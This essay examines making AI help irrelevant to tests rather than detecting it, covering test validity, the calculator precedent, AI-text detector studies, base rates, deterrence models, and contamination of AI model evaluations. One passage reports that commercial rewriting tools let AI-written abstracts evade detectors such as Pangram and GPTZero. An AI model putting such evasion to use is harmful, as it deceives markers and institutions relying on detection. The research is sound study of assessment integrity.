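# Designing tests so that AI help does not matter, instead of detecting it

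## What does it mean for AI help to be irrelevant to a test?

A test is a set of tasks used to draw a conclusion about whoever did them. A university might use an essay to judge whether a student can build an argument, and an employer might use a programming exercise to judge whether an applicant can write software. Generative AI, software such as ChatGPT that produces text or code, weakens these conclusions because people can now hand in good work without having the ability being tested. Forecasting tournaments, which rank people by how well they predict events, have the same problem. So do tests of AI models, where the hidden help is a leaked answer.

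One response to AI help is to detect and penalise it. In September 2025 Australia's higher education regulator, the Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency (TEQSA), published guidance that advises universities against relying mainly on this. *Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence* (Lodge, Bearman and colleagues, 2025) describes detecting AI use in assessments with certainty as "all but impossible" and sets out three alternatives. A university can permit AI within defined limits, design tasks in which AI use is irrelevant to showing the learning outcome (the knowledge or skill that a course promises), or supervise students directly to restrict unauthorised use.

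Permission and supervision are easy to picture, though Lodge and colleagues warn that allowing any AI use usually amounts to allowing AI to do the entire task. Irrelevance is harder to picture. It depends on what the tester wants to know, so the place to begin is the purpose of a score.

### What a score is for

A mark of 70 in a history exam matters only as evidence of the knowledge or ability that the exam is meant to measure, which testing specialists call the construct. Validity is how far a score supports the conclusion that someone draws from it, so it depends on the conclusion as much as on the test. For example, a dictation exercise may be good evidence that a child can spell but no evidence that the child can tell a story.

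Phillip Dawson, who co-directs a centre for assessment research at Deakin University, described validity more simply in a speech covered by Times Higher Education's *AI* (2025) as "assessing what we mean to assess". He gave the example of formatting references by hand, which he does not know how to do and does not care about. He would let students give such busy work to AI as long as they did whatever is intrinsic to the task themselves. Whether AI help matters therefore depends on what the test is meant to measure. If it measures historical argument, a program that tidies the bibliography does not weaken the evidence of the student's skill. If it measures referencing, the program does the work being assessed.

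### A definition, and two weaker ones

Write *θ* for the test taker's ability on the construct and *S* for the score. Help is irrelevant, in the strict sense, if test takers of any given ability have the same distribution of scores with the help as without it:

P(*S* ≤ *s* | *θ*, help) = P(*S* ≤ *s* | *θ*, no help), for every score *s* and every ability *θ*.

The definition compares distributions because people have good and bad days. Suppose a thousand students know exactly the same amount of chemistry, and a random half of them get a chatbot. If the help is irrelevant, the two halves will have the same distribution of marks, apart from chance, and a mark of 70 will be the same evidence of how much chemistry a student knows in either half.

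Besides satisfying the equation, a good test must give higher scores to people with more ability, because an exam so hard that everyone scores zero also satisfies the equation. Whether the equation holds depends on the particular help. A chatbot may raise scores on a task where a dictionary does not, and next year's chatbot may raise them where this year's does not.

Few tasks meet such a strict standard, and many testers don't need them to. Sometimes it is enough that AI help doesn't change how test-takers rank. A tailwind in a 100-metre final shortens every runner's time, but the fastest runner still wins. An employer who wants the best ten of a hundred applicants needs only the ranking to stay the same. A tester who compares scores with a fixed standard also needs the scores themselves to be unaffected. For the same reason, athletics officials don't recognise a sprint record if the tailwind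 exceeded two metres per second.

Uneven help can also change a ranking. Suppose three applicants would score 40, 60 and 80 unaided. If help adds ten points to each score, the order stays the same. If only the weakest applicant uses a chatbot and gains 30 points, that applicant scores 70 and overtakes the one with 60. If all three hand in the chatbot's answer, they may all tie at 90.

In other cases the help changes the score but not the conclusion drawn from it. If an employer needs a typist who can manage 40 words a minute, an applicant who types 70 on an old keyboard and 75 on a better one passes on either. But an applicant who types 38 on the old keyboard and 42 on the better one passes only on the better one. This kind of irrelevance is therefore most reliable when scores are far from the pass mark.

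Examiners can also design a question so that help is irrelevant to the skill being tested. College Board's *AP Calculus* guidance, for an American school exam, requires a student asked for the area of a region to write down the definite integral, the expression whose value is the area. The student may then use a calculator to work out the value. The calculator makes a correct number more likely, but the examiner still sees whether the student knew which integral to write. Where a built-in function would replace too much of the student's reasoning, as in finding the minimum of a curve, the student has to show the calculus as well.

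### Changing the rules and changing the task

Most universities responded to AI with rules. The University of Leeds adopted a "traffic light" system in which red means no AI, amber allows limited use and green encourages it. Corbin, Dawson and Liu (2025), in *Talk is cheap*, argue that such systems offer very little protection. They distinguish rule-only changes, which they call "discursive", from structural ones. A rule-only change alters what students are told but not the task, so it works only if students understand the instruction and choose to follow it. A structural change alters the task or its conditions, and works whether or not students follow instructions.

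In an article for The Conversation, republished by Stuff, the three researchers contrast two changes to a take-home essay. Telling students that they may use AI only for editing is a rule-only change. Replacing the essay with a series of in-class writing tasks, in which the teacher watches the work develop, is a structural change. With the take-home essay, a student who obeys the rule and one who does not may hand in work of the same quality, and the marker cannot reliably tell which is which.

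Corbin and colleagues call the result an "enforcement illusion". A traffic light on an essay question looks like the system used on roads but lacks the means of enforcement, so staff, students and employers may trust grades that depend on voluntary compliance.

Carrigan (2026), in *We need structural changes to assessment rather than discursive changes*, accepts the distinction but thinks this conceptual argument is overstated. He argues that many students want to learn and follow the rules, and that clear rules help them do both. Rules also give universities a basis for more precise misconduct procedures. He also worries that watching work develop requires small classes and stable relationships between teachers and students. With a large cohort, staff resort to digital platforms, where students can use AI again. These are good reasons to have rules, but they don't make the inference from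 a score sound, because someone who sees only the grade still cannot know who complied.

Most structural changes leave AI help relevant. Supervision, for example, physically limits access to outside help, whatever the student intends, but it doesn't make that help less useful. A chatbot would help a student writing in class as much as one writing at home, if the student in class could use it.

Suppose a chatbot adds 20 marks to an essay and 60 per cent of students use it at home. The average mark is 12 too high. If supervision cuts use to 5 per cent, the average error falls to one mark, but the few students who smuggle in a phone still gain 20. If the task is one where the chatbot adds no marks, the error is zero however many students use it, and the tester doesn't need to know who had a phone. Lodge and colleagues in effect concede the weakness of supervision when they ask universities how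 they verify that supposedly secure assessments "are not being routinely compromised".

### The calculator precedent

Examiners had already tried to make calculators irrelevant to exams by 1976, when the British Parliament also discussed supplying or banning them. Hansard (1976), the record of Parliament, shows that in October the MP Miss Harvie Anderson asked for an analysis of Scottish exam results that would compare pupils who had used calculators with those who had not. If it showed a benefit, she wanted the government either to supply calculators to every candidate or to ban them. The minister did not provide the comparison, but replied that the examination board believed its papers gave calculator users no significant advantage.

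The claim is still current in the Trends in International Mathematics and Science Study (TIMSS), which compares the mathematics and science of pupils in more than 70 countries. *TIMSS 2027 Assessment Frameworks* (von Davier and Kennedy, 2025) gives eighth-grade pupils an on-screen calculator with the four basic operations and a square root key, and describes the mathematics questions as "calculator-neutral", meaning that overall pupils should gain or lose nothing by using it. The exceptions are a very few questions that require a square root, mainly applications of Pythagoras' theorem. For an earlier round, *TIMSS 2019 Mathematics Framework* (Lindquist, Philpot and colleagues) bars fourth-grade pupils from using calculators at all. This restriction probably suits the younger group because half of their test concerns number, including the addition of four-digit numbers, which a calculator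 would do for them.

In *Graphics calculator use in examinations* (1996), Kemp, Kissane and Bradley, who taught mathematics at Murdoch University in Australia, use a small example to show how to write a neutral question. A graphics calculator can solve (*x* − 2)² = 9 numerically. If the question instead asks students to solve (*x* − 2)² = 8 exactly, the calculator gives about 4.83 and −0.83, but the examiner wants 2 ± 2√2. The examiner can also replace a number with a letter, as in (*x* − *a*)² = 9, which most calculators of the time could not solve, or ask students to explain why there are only two solutions.

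Writing a rule against a tool is easier than designing a test on which the tool doesn't help. In guidance for its A-level mathematics exams, Pearson (2025) explains a line that it prints on some questions: "Solutions relying on calculator technology are not acceptable." By itself, this line would change only the rules. Pearson also requires candidates to show all stages of their working, which at least gives the marker something to inspect.

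Questions meant to be neutral may not be neutral in practice. *The use of on-screen calculator as a digital tool in technology-enhanced items* (Ersan and Parlak, 2023) examined two supposedly neutral questions about a water tank from TIMSS 2019, using data from 12 countries and four regions or cities. It modelled the odds of a correct answer from each pupil's overall mathematics score, and adding whether the pupil had used the calculator improved the model everywhere. Among pupils with equal mathematics scores, calculator users were generally more often right, although in some countries the gap closed or reversed among pupils who scored 600 or more on a scale centred on 500.

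This may be a breach of the strict definition, but the pupils chose whether to use the calculator. Only those who had seen how to solve the problem had something to type in, which could produce the same pattern even if the calculator didn't help. Only a trial that gave calculators to a random half of the pupils would settle the question.

The Scottish board's own approach lasted about twenty years. Tes' *Exam hall ban on super calculator* (1996) quotes the board's depute chief executive, Peter Kimber, as saying that it had previously been able to adjust its questions so that candidates with more sophisticated calculators gained no advantage. Replacing a number with a letter had worked against calculators that handled only numbers, but Texas Instruments then brought out the TI-92, which could also manipulate algebraic symbols. The board could not rewrite its questions in time for the next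 year's exams, so it banned the machine.

Kemp and colleagues anticipated this, and also objected that neutral questions can turn out harder than the examiner intended and can give pupils the false impression that mathematics is of no use for practical problems, where the numbers are known. A question rewritten so that a calculator doesn't help may measure a slightly different construct. They thought neutral exams were defensible as a short-term response to unequal access to calculators, but unwise in the long term.

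### When the test taker is a model

An AI evaluation is a test taken by an AI model. The construct might be the ability to solve unfamiliar programming problems, and a developer or a government may use the score to decide whether the model is safe to release. The unseen help is usually the answers themselves. Models learn from enormous collections of text, and if that text includes the test questions and their solutions, the model can reproduce a solution that it could not have worked out. Contamination is exposure to test questions or answers, in training or during the test, that raises the score without raising the ability.

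The same definition of irrelevance applies to tests of models, with *θ* as the model's ability and "help" as exposure to the answers. TEQSA's alternatives also apply, with some adjustment. A tester can let the model search the internet and interpret the score as that of a model with a search engine. Alternatively, the tester can restrict help by keeping the questions secret and cutting off internet access, or write new questions of the same kind so that old answers are useless.

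A student has to bring a phone into the exam hall, whereas a model may have learned the answers months before the test began. An instruction to ignore those answers would be an extreme case of a rule-only change, because the model may be unable to tell what it remembers from what it has worked out. Ability is also harder to hold fixed, because leaked questions may teach a model some real mathematics along with the answers, as past papers do for a student. A higher score after a leak can therefore be part learning and part memory.

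## How well can AI help be detected in finished work?

A marker usually has only the text to judge whether AI helped with an essay written at home, and early evidence suggested that people were bad at this. Peter Scarfe and Etienne Roesch, who teach psychology at the University of Reading in England, had ChatGPT answer undergraduate exams and submitted the answers as the work of 33 invented students. The markers did not know about the study. According to the University of Reading's *AI generated exam answers undetected in real world test* (2024), 94 per cent of the AI answers went undetected, and on average they earned higher grades than real students' answers. The BBC's *AI exam submissions can go undetected* adds that the AI did well in modules from the first two years but struggled in the final year.

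The Reading markers weren't looking for AI, and people who look for it do somewhat better. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, asked five admissions officers at an American master's programme in public policy to judge up to 100 application essays each, half of them probably written by AI. If one AI essay and one human essay are drawn at random, the AI essay has the more suspicious rating about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The labels came from GPTZero, a commercial detector, so the 70 per cent measures how far the officers agreed with the software. The software seems reasonably reliable, since it flagged almost nobody who applied before ChatGPT existed. It flagged 56 per cent of those who applied in 2025, all of whom had to sign a statement that they had not used generative AI.

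### How text detectors work

Chatbots write by repeatedly predicting the next word. One kind of detector applies the same prediction to a finished text, to see how predictable its wording is. Suppose a language model gives the first word of a text probability *p*₁, the second word probability *p*₂ in light of the first, and so on for *n* words. The usual measure, perplexity, is

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

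Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text's words are to a language model. A text has a perplexity of 10 if the model gave every word a one in ten chance, and 50 if it gave every word a one in fifty chance. AI text tends to score low because models mostly produce likely words. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, GPTZero relies on perplexity and on "burstiness", which is how much that unpredictability varies across a text.

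Predictable wording is weak evidence of who wrote a text, because some documents, such as tenancy agreements, are predictable whoever drafts them. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compares 135,389 academic texts before and after professional editing, and reports that detectors based on word statistics had high false positive rates and often rated a text as more likely to be AI-written after an editor had improved it. In *Humanized but Still True?*, Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026) had two recent models rewrite news items and speeches from American federal agencies in stereotypically AI-like prose, with long sentences and abstract nouns. Two predictability-based detectors rated the AI version as more likely to be AI-written than the human original in fewer than 40 per cent of pairs, which is worse than chance.

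Pangram and Originality.ai, two other commercial detectors, are classifiers. The developer collects many texts known to come from people or from AI and trains a neural network to tell them apart, without specifying which features of the wording matter. The network will at first flag some human writing as AI, so the developer can search a large stock of human text for these errors, add them to the training data and train it again. Pangram says that repeating this process, called "hard-negative mining", has pushed its false positive rate towards zero. Fortune's *How can you tell if AI wrote something* (2025) points out that detectors trained on examples are less accurate on text unlike their training data, which go out of date as new models appear.

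By late 2026 a tester could also ask a general-purpose model whether AI wrote a text. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested models on one document at a time, with a fixed prompt, no web access and no samples for comparison. On 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each caught 97 per cent of the texts written entirely by AI. Of 9,687 English texts by people, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. Pangram employs one of the paper's authors, though the results are at least as favourable to its competitors. The ability is recent, since on a smaller sample GPT-4o, a 2024 model, was right about who wrote the prose only 55 per cent of the time, against 94 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2.

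### Where to set the threshold

A detector usually returns a score *s* between 0 and 1, and someone has to choose the threshold *τ* at which a score becomes a flag. The two rates that matter both depend on this choice:

false positive rate = P(*s* ≥ *τ* | a person wrote the text)

catch rate = P(*s* ≥ *τ* | AI wrote the text)

Raising a detector's threshold protects more honest writers but lets more AI text through. A university worried about false accusations will want a high threshold, while a website removing fake reviews may prefer a low one. But detectors use different scales, so a score of 0.9 may mean something quite different from one product to another, and buyers learn little by comparing two products at the same threshold.

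Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, propose a "policy cap" to get around this. The tester decides what false positive rate is tolerable, such as 0.5 per cent, and adjusts each detector's threshold to meet that limit on human writing of the relevant kind. The tester then compares how much AI text each detector still catches. They tried this on 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including novels, résumés, news and reviews, each matched with AI versions from four models. They tested three commercial detectors and RoBERTa, an older free one trained on the output of GPT-2. The ranges below run from the model whose text was easiest to catch to the one whose text was hardest.

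| Detector | AI passages missed at a 0.5% cap | AI passages missed at a 1% cap |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.1–0.4% | 0.05–0.3% |
| Originality.ai | 0.8–23% | 0.4–14% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 0.2–2.9% |
| RoBERTa | over 99% | over 99% |

GPTZero works well if it is allowed to wrongly flag up to 1 per cent of human passages, but it can't meet a limit below about 0.7 per cent without also clearing the AI text. It wrongly flagged about 14 of the 1,992 human passages, or 0.7 per cent, at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. Those passages evidently scored as high as the AI text, so raising the threshold could not separate them. A buyer who looked only at GPTZero's average accuracy would not learn this.

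Detection is harder on short texts, which contain less evidence. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram wrongly flagged 0.75 per cent of restaurant reviews, which averaged 133 words, but no novel excerpts or résumés, which ran to 800 words or more. It wrongly flagged 2.5 per cent of restaurant reviews under 50 words. GPTZero missed a fifth of the reviews of that length written by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, while Pangram missed 7 per cent. Originality.ai returned no score for some very short passages. Text detectors cannot help with multiple-choice exams or most of what a forecasting tournament collects, because a ticked box or a number, such as a forecast of 70 per cent, has no writing style. Testers who suspect that a model has memorised leaked answers also need other methods.

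### Plain prompts and imitated authors

In June 2026 Epoch AI tested the three commercial detectors on newer models. It used 495 human-written passages of about 500 words, all from before ChatGPT, by 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 297 passages from short, plain prompts, such as a request for a short story about a lost dog. They wrote another 297 after being shown five passages by one of these writers and told to write something new in the same style.

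| Detector | Human passages flagged | Plain AI passages missed | Imitations missed | Scientific imitations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | 0.3% | 18% | 29% |

The detectors almost always caught AI text written from a plain prompt, and only Originality.ai flagged any human writing as AI, most of it fiction. AI text that imitated human writing escaped detection much more often in science than in fiction, where no detector missed more than 5 per cent. Pangram did worst on scientific prose by Gemini, missing 16 of 33 passages. Epoch AI counted a verdict of "mixed" authorship as a miss. Counting it as a catch lowers Pangram's miss rate on imitations from 10 to 6 per cent and GPTZero's from 11 to 9.

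Zero errors in 495 passages is compatible with a true false positive rate of up to about 0.6 per cent. At that rate, a university checking a hundred thousand human-written essays would wrongly flag about 600. Larger samples, including the 9,687 texts that Desai and colleagues used, suggest that Pangram's rate is lower. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram 4 flagged two of 20,100 web pages from a control period. It did less well outside English, catching 71 per cent of the AI texts in a multilingual benchmark.

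Students may not write like published authors, and many write in a second language. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) cites a small 2023 study by Liang and colleagues, in which many public detectors wrongly flagged non-native writers more often than native ones. Isley and colleagues found no such bias in their admissions essays, either against international applicants or against those who had taken an English test. The bias therefore seems specific to certain detectors, so a university would have to check the one it buys.

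Specialists still disagree about how reliable AI detectors are. The computer scientist Traynor and his co-authors call commercial detectors "poorly suited for deployment in academic or high-stakes contexts" in a paper publicised by the University of Florida (2026). That same spring, in *The Problem with AI Detector Companies*, Requarth corrected his earlier scepticism after talking to independent computer scientists, and accepted that Pangram is quite accurate on text written entirely by major models. The evidence now favours Requarth on that narrow question. But much of what students hand in mixes human and AI writing, and some students will try to avoid being caught.

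### Edited text and generated text

Many universities would permit a student to work out an argument, write it up and ask a chatbot to improve the English, but would punish a student who asked the chatbot for the whole essay. A useful detector would have to tell these two cases apart.

Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested this on 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. About half dated from 2013 to 2015 and the rest from 2023 to 2025. A Gemini model rewrote each abstract to improve the prose, and separately wrote a new abstract from the body of the article. Pangram flagged 64 per cent of the improved abstracts from the older period and 80 per cent of those from the newer one, while GPTZero flagged 38 and 49 per cent. Pangram flagged 97 per cent of the newly written abstracts, and GPTZero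 about 85 per cent. A marker therefore can't tell from a flag which of the two students wrote the essay.

Karr and colleagues describe the improved abstracts as light edits and use them to represent the help that a university might allow. But they instructed the model to make the prose better and more human-sounding, with at least some changes, which goes well beyond correcting grammar. The organisers of NeurIPS (2026), a large AI research conference, tested lighter edits on ten human-written passages of 100 words each. Pangram flagged none of the passages when a model only proofread them or only polished awkward phrases. With so few passages, a true flag rate as high as a quarter could still produce no flags. Still, the two results are consistent if Pangram ignores corrections but flags text once a model has replaced much of the wording.

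Part of the difficulty is that there is no agreed definition of AI writing. Desai and colleagues count any human text that has passed through a model as AI prose. In the most lightly edited version of one of their datasets, the model had changed a median of 2 per cent of the words. Pangram's developers require more editing than that before they call a text AI-assisted. Two people using different definitions could therefore correctly report very different catch rates for the same detector on lightly edited texts.

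Pangram flagged none of the untouched abstracts from 2013 to 2015 but 15 per cent of those from 2023 to 2025. The rate for the later period was 27 per cent in theology and 2 per cent in chemistry. Undeclared AI help is a more likely explanation for most of the flags than false alarms, although nobody can confirm it for any particular paper. Long and academic words do go with higher scores, but theologians presumably used such words in 2013 too, when Pangram flagged none of their abstracts.

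Karr and colleagues then passed the AI versions through a commercial tool that rewrites text to evade detectors, after which Pangram and GPTZero each missed at least 96 per cent of them. The researchers did not check whether the rewritten abstracts kept the right meaning, so some might have failed as abstracts. A year earlier, Jabarian and Imas had tried a different tool. Pangram still caught at least 95 per cent of the AI text in every genre, while GPTZero missed around half or more in most genres. Catch rates for text rewritten to evade detection evidently depend on the combination of detector and rewriting tool, and on the version of each.

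### What a flag is worth

A marker who sees a flag wants to know how likely it is that AI wrote the essay. Neither the false positive rate nor the catch rate answers this by itself, because the answer also depends on how common AI essays are. If *π* is the share of essays that AI wrote, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false positive rate, then

share of flags that are right = *cπ* / (*cπ* + *f*(1 − *π*)).

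If AI wrote 300 of 1,000 essays, a detector with a 90 per cent catch rate and a 0.5 per cent false positive rate would flag 270 AI essays and, on average, 3.5 human ones. Nearly 99 per cent of its flags would be right. It would also be fairly safe to assume that a human wrote an unflagged essay, since only 30 of the 726 or so would be from AI.

If all 300 students use a rewriting tool and the catch rate falls to 4 per cent, roughly the best that Karr and colleagues observed, the detector flags 12 AI essays and misses 288. It still flags 3.5 human essays, so more than a fifth of the accused are innocent. A clean result is also almost worthless, because it lowers the chance that AI wrote a given essay only from 30 per cent to 29 per cent. The false positive rate hasn't changed, so a vendor could still advertise it truthfully.

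The share of essays written by AI matters as well. If AI wrote only 10 of the 1,000 essays, a detector that catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the rest makes 9 correct accusations and about 5 false ones. At that false positive rate, an honest student who writes 40 essays has an 18 per cent chance of being wrongly flagged at least once, if the errors are independent. At a rate of one in 10,000, which is closer to what the largest samples suggest for Pangram on English text, the chance is 0.4 per cent. A university choosing between two such detectors should therefore care a great deal about the difference, even though it looks small.

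These calculations leave out a real benefit, which is that the detector deters some students from using AI. They also treat every AI essay as equally easy to catch. In practice, careless or naive users are easier to catch than those who set out to deceive, so the students who face punishment may be the ones who did least to hide their AI use, including some who thought it was allowed.

### Detectors in use

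In 2026 the NeurIPS track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, required authors to write the papers substantially themselves and to use AI only for copy-editing and similar changes. The chairs ran 969 submissions through the AI detector Pangram, which splits a text into windows of 250 to 350 words and scores each one. It flagged every window in 273 submissions, or 28 per cent.

The chairs found this surprisingly high and looked for ways it could be wrong. They ran Pangram on 159 papers from a similar conference in 2022, before ChatGPT, and it flagged less than half the text in every paper. They also worried that a few AI sentences could get a whole window flagged, so they repeated the analysis with windows of about 100 words. The share of submissions with at least 90 per cent of their windows flagged fell from 43 to 13 per cent. But the shorter windows also missed more AI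 writing. When the chairs had ChatGPT write ten papers from scratch, all ten reached the 90 per cent mark with the default windows, and only seven did with the shorter ones. The chairs accepted this to make fewer false accusations.

The chairs rejected 178 submissions outright. They rejected 77 of these solely for scoring 90 per cent or more. The other 101 had lower scores but also other grounds for suspicion, such as a declaration that the authors had not used AI. Another 123 submissions scored between 80 and 90 per cent, and their authors could appeal by supplying a version history that showed the substance of the paper before AI was used. The checks make it very unlikely that many of the rejected papers were written without AI. They are less reassuring about authors who wrote a full draft and then had a model restructure the sentences, which the chairs classed as borderline.

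Australian Catholic University had a worse experience with an earlier product, the AI detector that the plagiarism-checking company Turnitin launched in 2023. Drawing on internal documents, Bergin (2025) reports in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* that the university registered nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90 per cent of them related to AI. The university called these figures "substantially overstated", but said that it had dismissed around a quarter of all referrals after investigation and that it immediately dismissed any case that rested on the detector alone. However, the emails and documents that Bergin obtained suggest that staff regularly relied only on the detector's report.

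One nursing student waited six months before the university cleared her. During that time her transcript read "results withheld", and she believes this was partly why she missed out on a graduate job. The detector marked a paramedic student's essay as 84 per cent AI, and he supplied dozens of pages of evidence in his defence. When he asked for the university's evidence, it sent him his own essay without the highlighting. University staff also asked students for handwritten notes and internet search histories. The university dropped the detector in March 2025, after knowing about its problems for more than a year.

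A dismissed referral doesn't prove that the student was innocent, so these figures can't give the detector's false positive rate. They also aren't direct evidence against the newer products. But much of the harm came from the procedure, in which a score was enough to start a case and the student had to disprove it. A better detector would only make such cases rarer. White and Curtis (2026), in *Students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct*, recommend that universities avoid wrongful AI accusations by redesigning assessment, such as through more supervised exams and in-class presentations.

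### Who did the thinking?

Even when a detector is right about who wrote the text, it may miss the kind of AI help the tester cares about. *An analysis of AI generated content*, which applies the NeurIPS method to other research papers, notes that Pangram measures writing style and does not directly show whether AI contributed to other phases of the research. Similarly, a student could ask a chatbot for a thesis, three supporting arguments and the best objection, then write the essay by hand. The prose would be human, even though most of the ideas came from the chatbot.

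Researchers have begun to look for AI ideas as well as AI prose. For *IdeaLens* (2026), 17 computer science students and academics wrote 50 stories from outlines of stories by an OpenAI model, without seeing the originals. The results combine a model's ideas with a person's words. On stories of this kind, Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 correctly attributed the ideas to AI 98 per cent of the time. Other strong models varied widely, with GPT-6.1 Sol at 72 per cent and Gemini 4 Argon at 30. Nobody yet knows whether this works on student essays, where the set question and the reading list already fix much of the content, and where a student may accept only some of a chatbot's suggestions.

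Even if a detector could reliably identify where an essay's ideas came from, it would not show whether the student understands them. One student may take an argument from a chatbot, test it against the sources and master it. Another may repeat a lecturer's argument without understanding it, and a perfect detector would correctly find no AI help in that essay.

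## When does theory favour changing the task over checking the test taker?

A detector that catches few people can still be useful if it deters many more. Whether it deters them depends on what they stand to gain and lose. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974; first published in 1968) assumes that people break a rule when they expect to gain more from doing so than from any other use of their time.

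The same reasoning applies to hidden AI help. Suppose the help is worth *g* to a test taker who gets away with it. The tester catches it with probability *d*, and then the test taker loses the gain and pays a penalty *F*. Someone who cares only about the average outcome will do without the help if

*dF* > (1 − *d*)*g*.

If *d* is 0.9, any penalty above 0.11*g* is enough, so cancelling the mark provides most of the deterrence. If *d* is 0.04, roughly the best catch rate for essays rewritten to evade detectors, the penalty has to exceed 24*g*. For help worth 10 marks, that is equivalent to losing more than 240 marks. In Becker's model, offenders keep the gain even when caught, which raises the two thresholds to 1.11*g* and 25*g*.

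In theory, severe punishment can make up for a low catch rate. Catching people costs money and a fine costs society almost nothing, so if offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is to catch very few and punish them severely. Becker thinks this may explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined harsh sentences with little chance of conviction. But he also reports that offenders seem to respond more to the chance of conviction than to the severity of the sentence. If students are the same, a rare but severe penalty will deter fewer of them than the theory implies.

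Expulsion is about the harshest penalty a university can impose, and a severe penalty is hard to defend when many of the accused are innocent. False accusations also weaken deterrence, because honest students risk punishment too. If they face the same penalty with probability *f*, the condition for deterrence becomes (*d* − *f*)*F* > (1 − *d*)*g*. With *d* at 0.04 and *f* at 0.005, the penalty has to exceed about 27*g*.

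### Why cheating and checking both persist

The deterrence condition treats the chance of being caught as fixed, but testers check less when they expect little cheating. Game theorists model this as an "inspection game". *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the field to work on arms control in the 1960s.

In the version that Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, use, a check costs the inspector *k* and a successful catch is worth *r*. Offenders keep their gain, as in Becker's essay. If every student is honest, checking wastes effort, so markers stop. Once they stop, cheating pays, and once enough students cheat, checking pays again. The only stable outcome is a mixture in which neither side can do better by changing its behaviour:

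share who cheat = *k*/*r*

share checked = *g*/*F*

In a game between students and a marker, if a check takes an hour and the marker would give up ten hours to catch a cheat, a tenth of students cheat. Doubling the penalty halves the amount of checking but doesn't change the share who cheat. Reducing the gain from cheating also reduces checking but not cheating, unless the gain disappears altogether, in which case nobody has a reason to cheat.

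Real people are less calculating. Rauhut and Junker had 196 people play a version in which some could steal money from each other and others could pay to inspect them. For the payoffs they chose, a higher penalty should in theory have left theft at 50 per cent and cut inspection from 83 to 20 per cent. Instead it reduced both, and seemed to affect theft more. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, also find that high penalties can matter when people in a limited population copy whoever is doing well. But in their model, neither the penalty nor the gain matters when inspectors are extremely scarce, which is closer to the situation in a large university with a few integrity officers.

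Another assumption of the game is that a check always exposes a cheat. If it does so only with probability *d*, the share who cheat becomes *k*/(*dr*). Suppose the burden of a check (*k*) is 5 per cent of the value of a catch (*r*). About 6 per cent of students cheat if checks expose 90 per cent of cheats. If checks expose only 4 per cent, checking isn't worthwhile even when everyone cheats, so everyone does. Software makes the initial check easy, but somebody still has to investigate each flag.

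A university can avoid this result by committing to check a fixed share of work whatever it finds. But it would then have to keep paying for checks that catch almost nobody, which is hard to justify in a budget. Changing the task so that help adds nothing doesn't require this commitment, because *g* is then zero and even a slight penalty or inconvenience is enough to deter use.

A partial reduction in *g* may also have a larger effect than the inspection game implies. *Mathematical Modelling of Ethical AI Use in Higher Education* (2026) treats AI use as a norm that students pick up from one another, and finds that a modest change in assessment design can tip a whole cohort from one norm to another. This result comes from a model, and a particular course may not have a tipping point that a modest change would reach.

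### When a score survives help

A tester who wants to reduce *g* has to know how help changes scores. Suppose three students would score 40, 60 and 90 by themselves. Each can instead hand in an answer written entirely by AI, which earns the AI-alone score. If each student hands in the better answer, their scores are as follows.

| Unaided score | Score if AI alone gets 75 | Score if AI alone gets 95 |
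|---|---|---|
| 40 | 75 | 95 |
| 60 | 75 | 95 |
| 90 | 90 | 95 |

When AI alone gets 75, the test can't distinguish the two weaker students, but the strongest still stands out. A tester who only wants to know who can reach 80 can still find out. When AI alone gets 95, the scores give no information about any of the three. A test can therefore still identify the best candidates after it has stopped distinguishing among the rest. If the AI-alone score is 75 and rises by 10 points a year, it will reach 90 after eighteen months, and the test will no longer identify the best candidates either.

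This example assumes that people either use the AI's answer or ignore it, but many combine its work with their own. Suppose everyone's assisted score is a constant plus 0.2 times their ability. The better student still has the higher expected score, but that alone doesn't guarantee that the test will rank students reliably.

But scores also contain noise, such as a lucky choice of question or a generous marker. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people:

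reliability = variance from ability / (variance from ability + variance from noise).

If ability has a standard deviation of 20 points and noise has a standard deviation of 5, reliability without help is 400/425, or 0.94. With help, the standard deviation due to ability falls to 4 while the noise stays the same, so reliability falls to 16/41, or 0.39. If ability and noise both follow a bell curve, the more able of two randomly chosen students gets the higher mark 92 per cent of the time without help and 71 per cent of the time with it.

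A longer test would average out some of the noise, but getting back to 0.94 would take 25 times as many questions of the same kind. Finding a task on which ability makes more difference would usually be easier.

### When AI blurs a signal and when it sharpens one

In economics, Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) showed that employers can learn something about a worker from a qualification even if the worker learned nothing useful by getting it, as long as the qualification is harder to get for people with less ability.

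For example, suppose a certificate raises a worker's pay by £10,000, and the effort of earning it is equivalent to losing £4,000 for an able worker and £14,000 for a less able one. Only able workers earn it, so the certificate identifies them. If AI reduces these costs to £2,000 and £6,000, both kinds of worker earn the certificate and it no longer distinguishes them. If the costs fall to £1,000 and £11,000 instead, still only able workers earn it, and with less effort. The certificate identifies able workers as long as the raise lies between the two costs.

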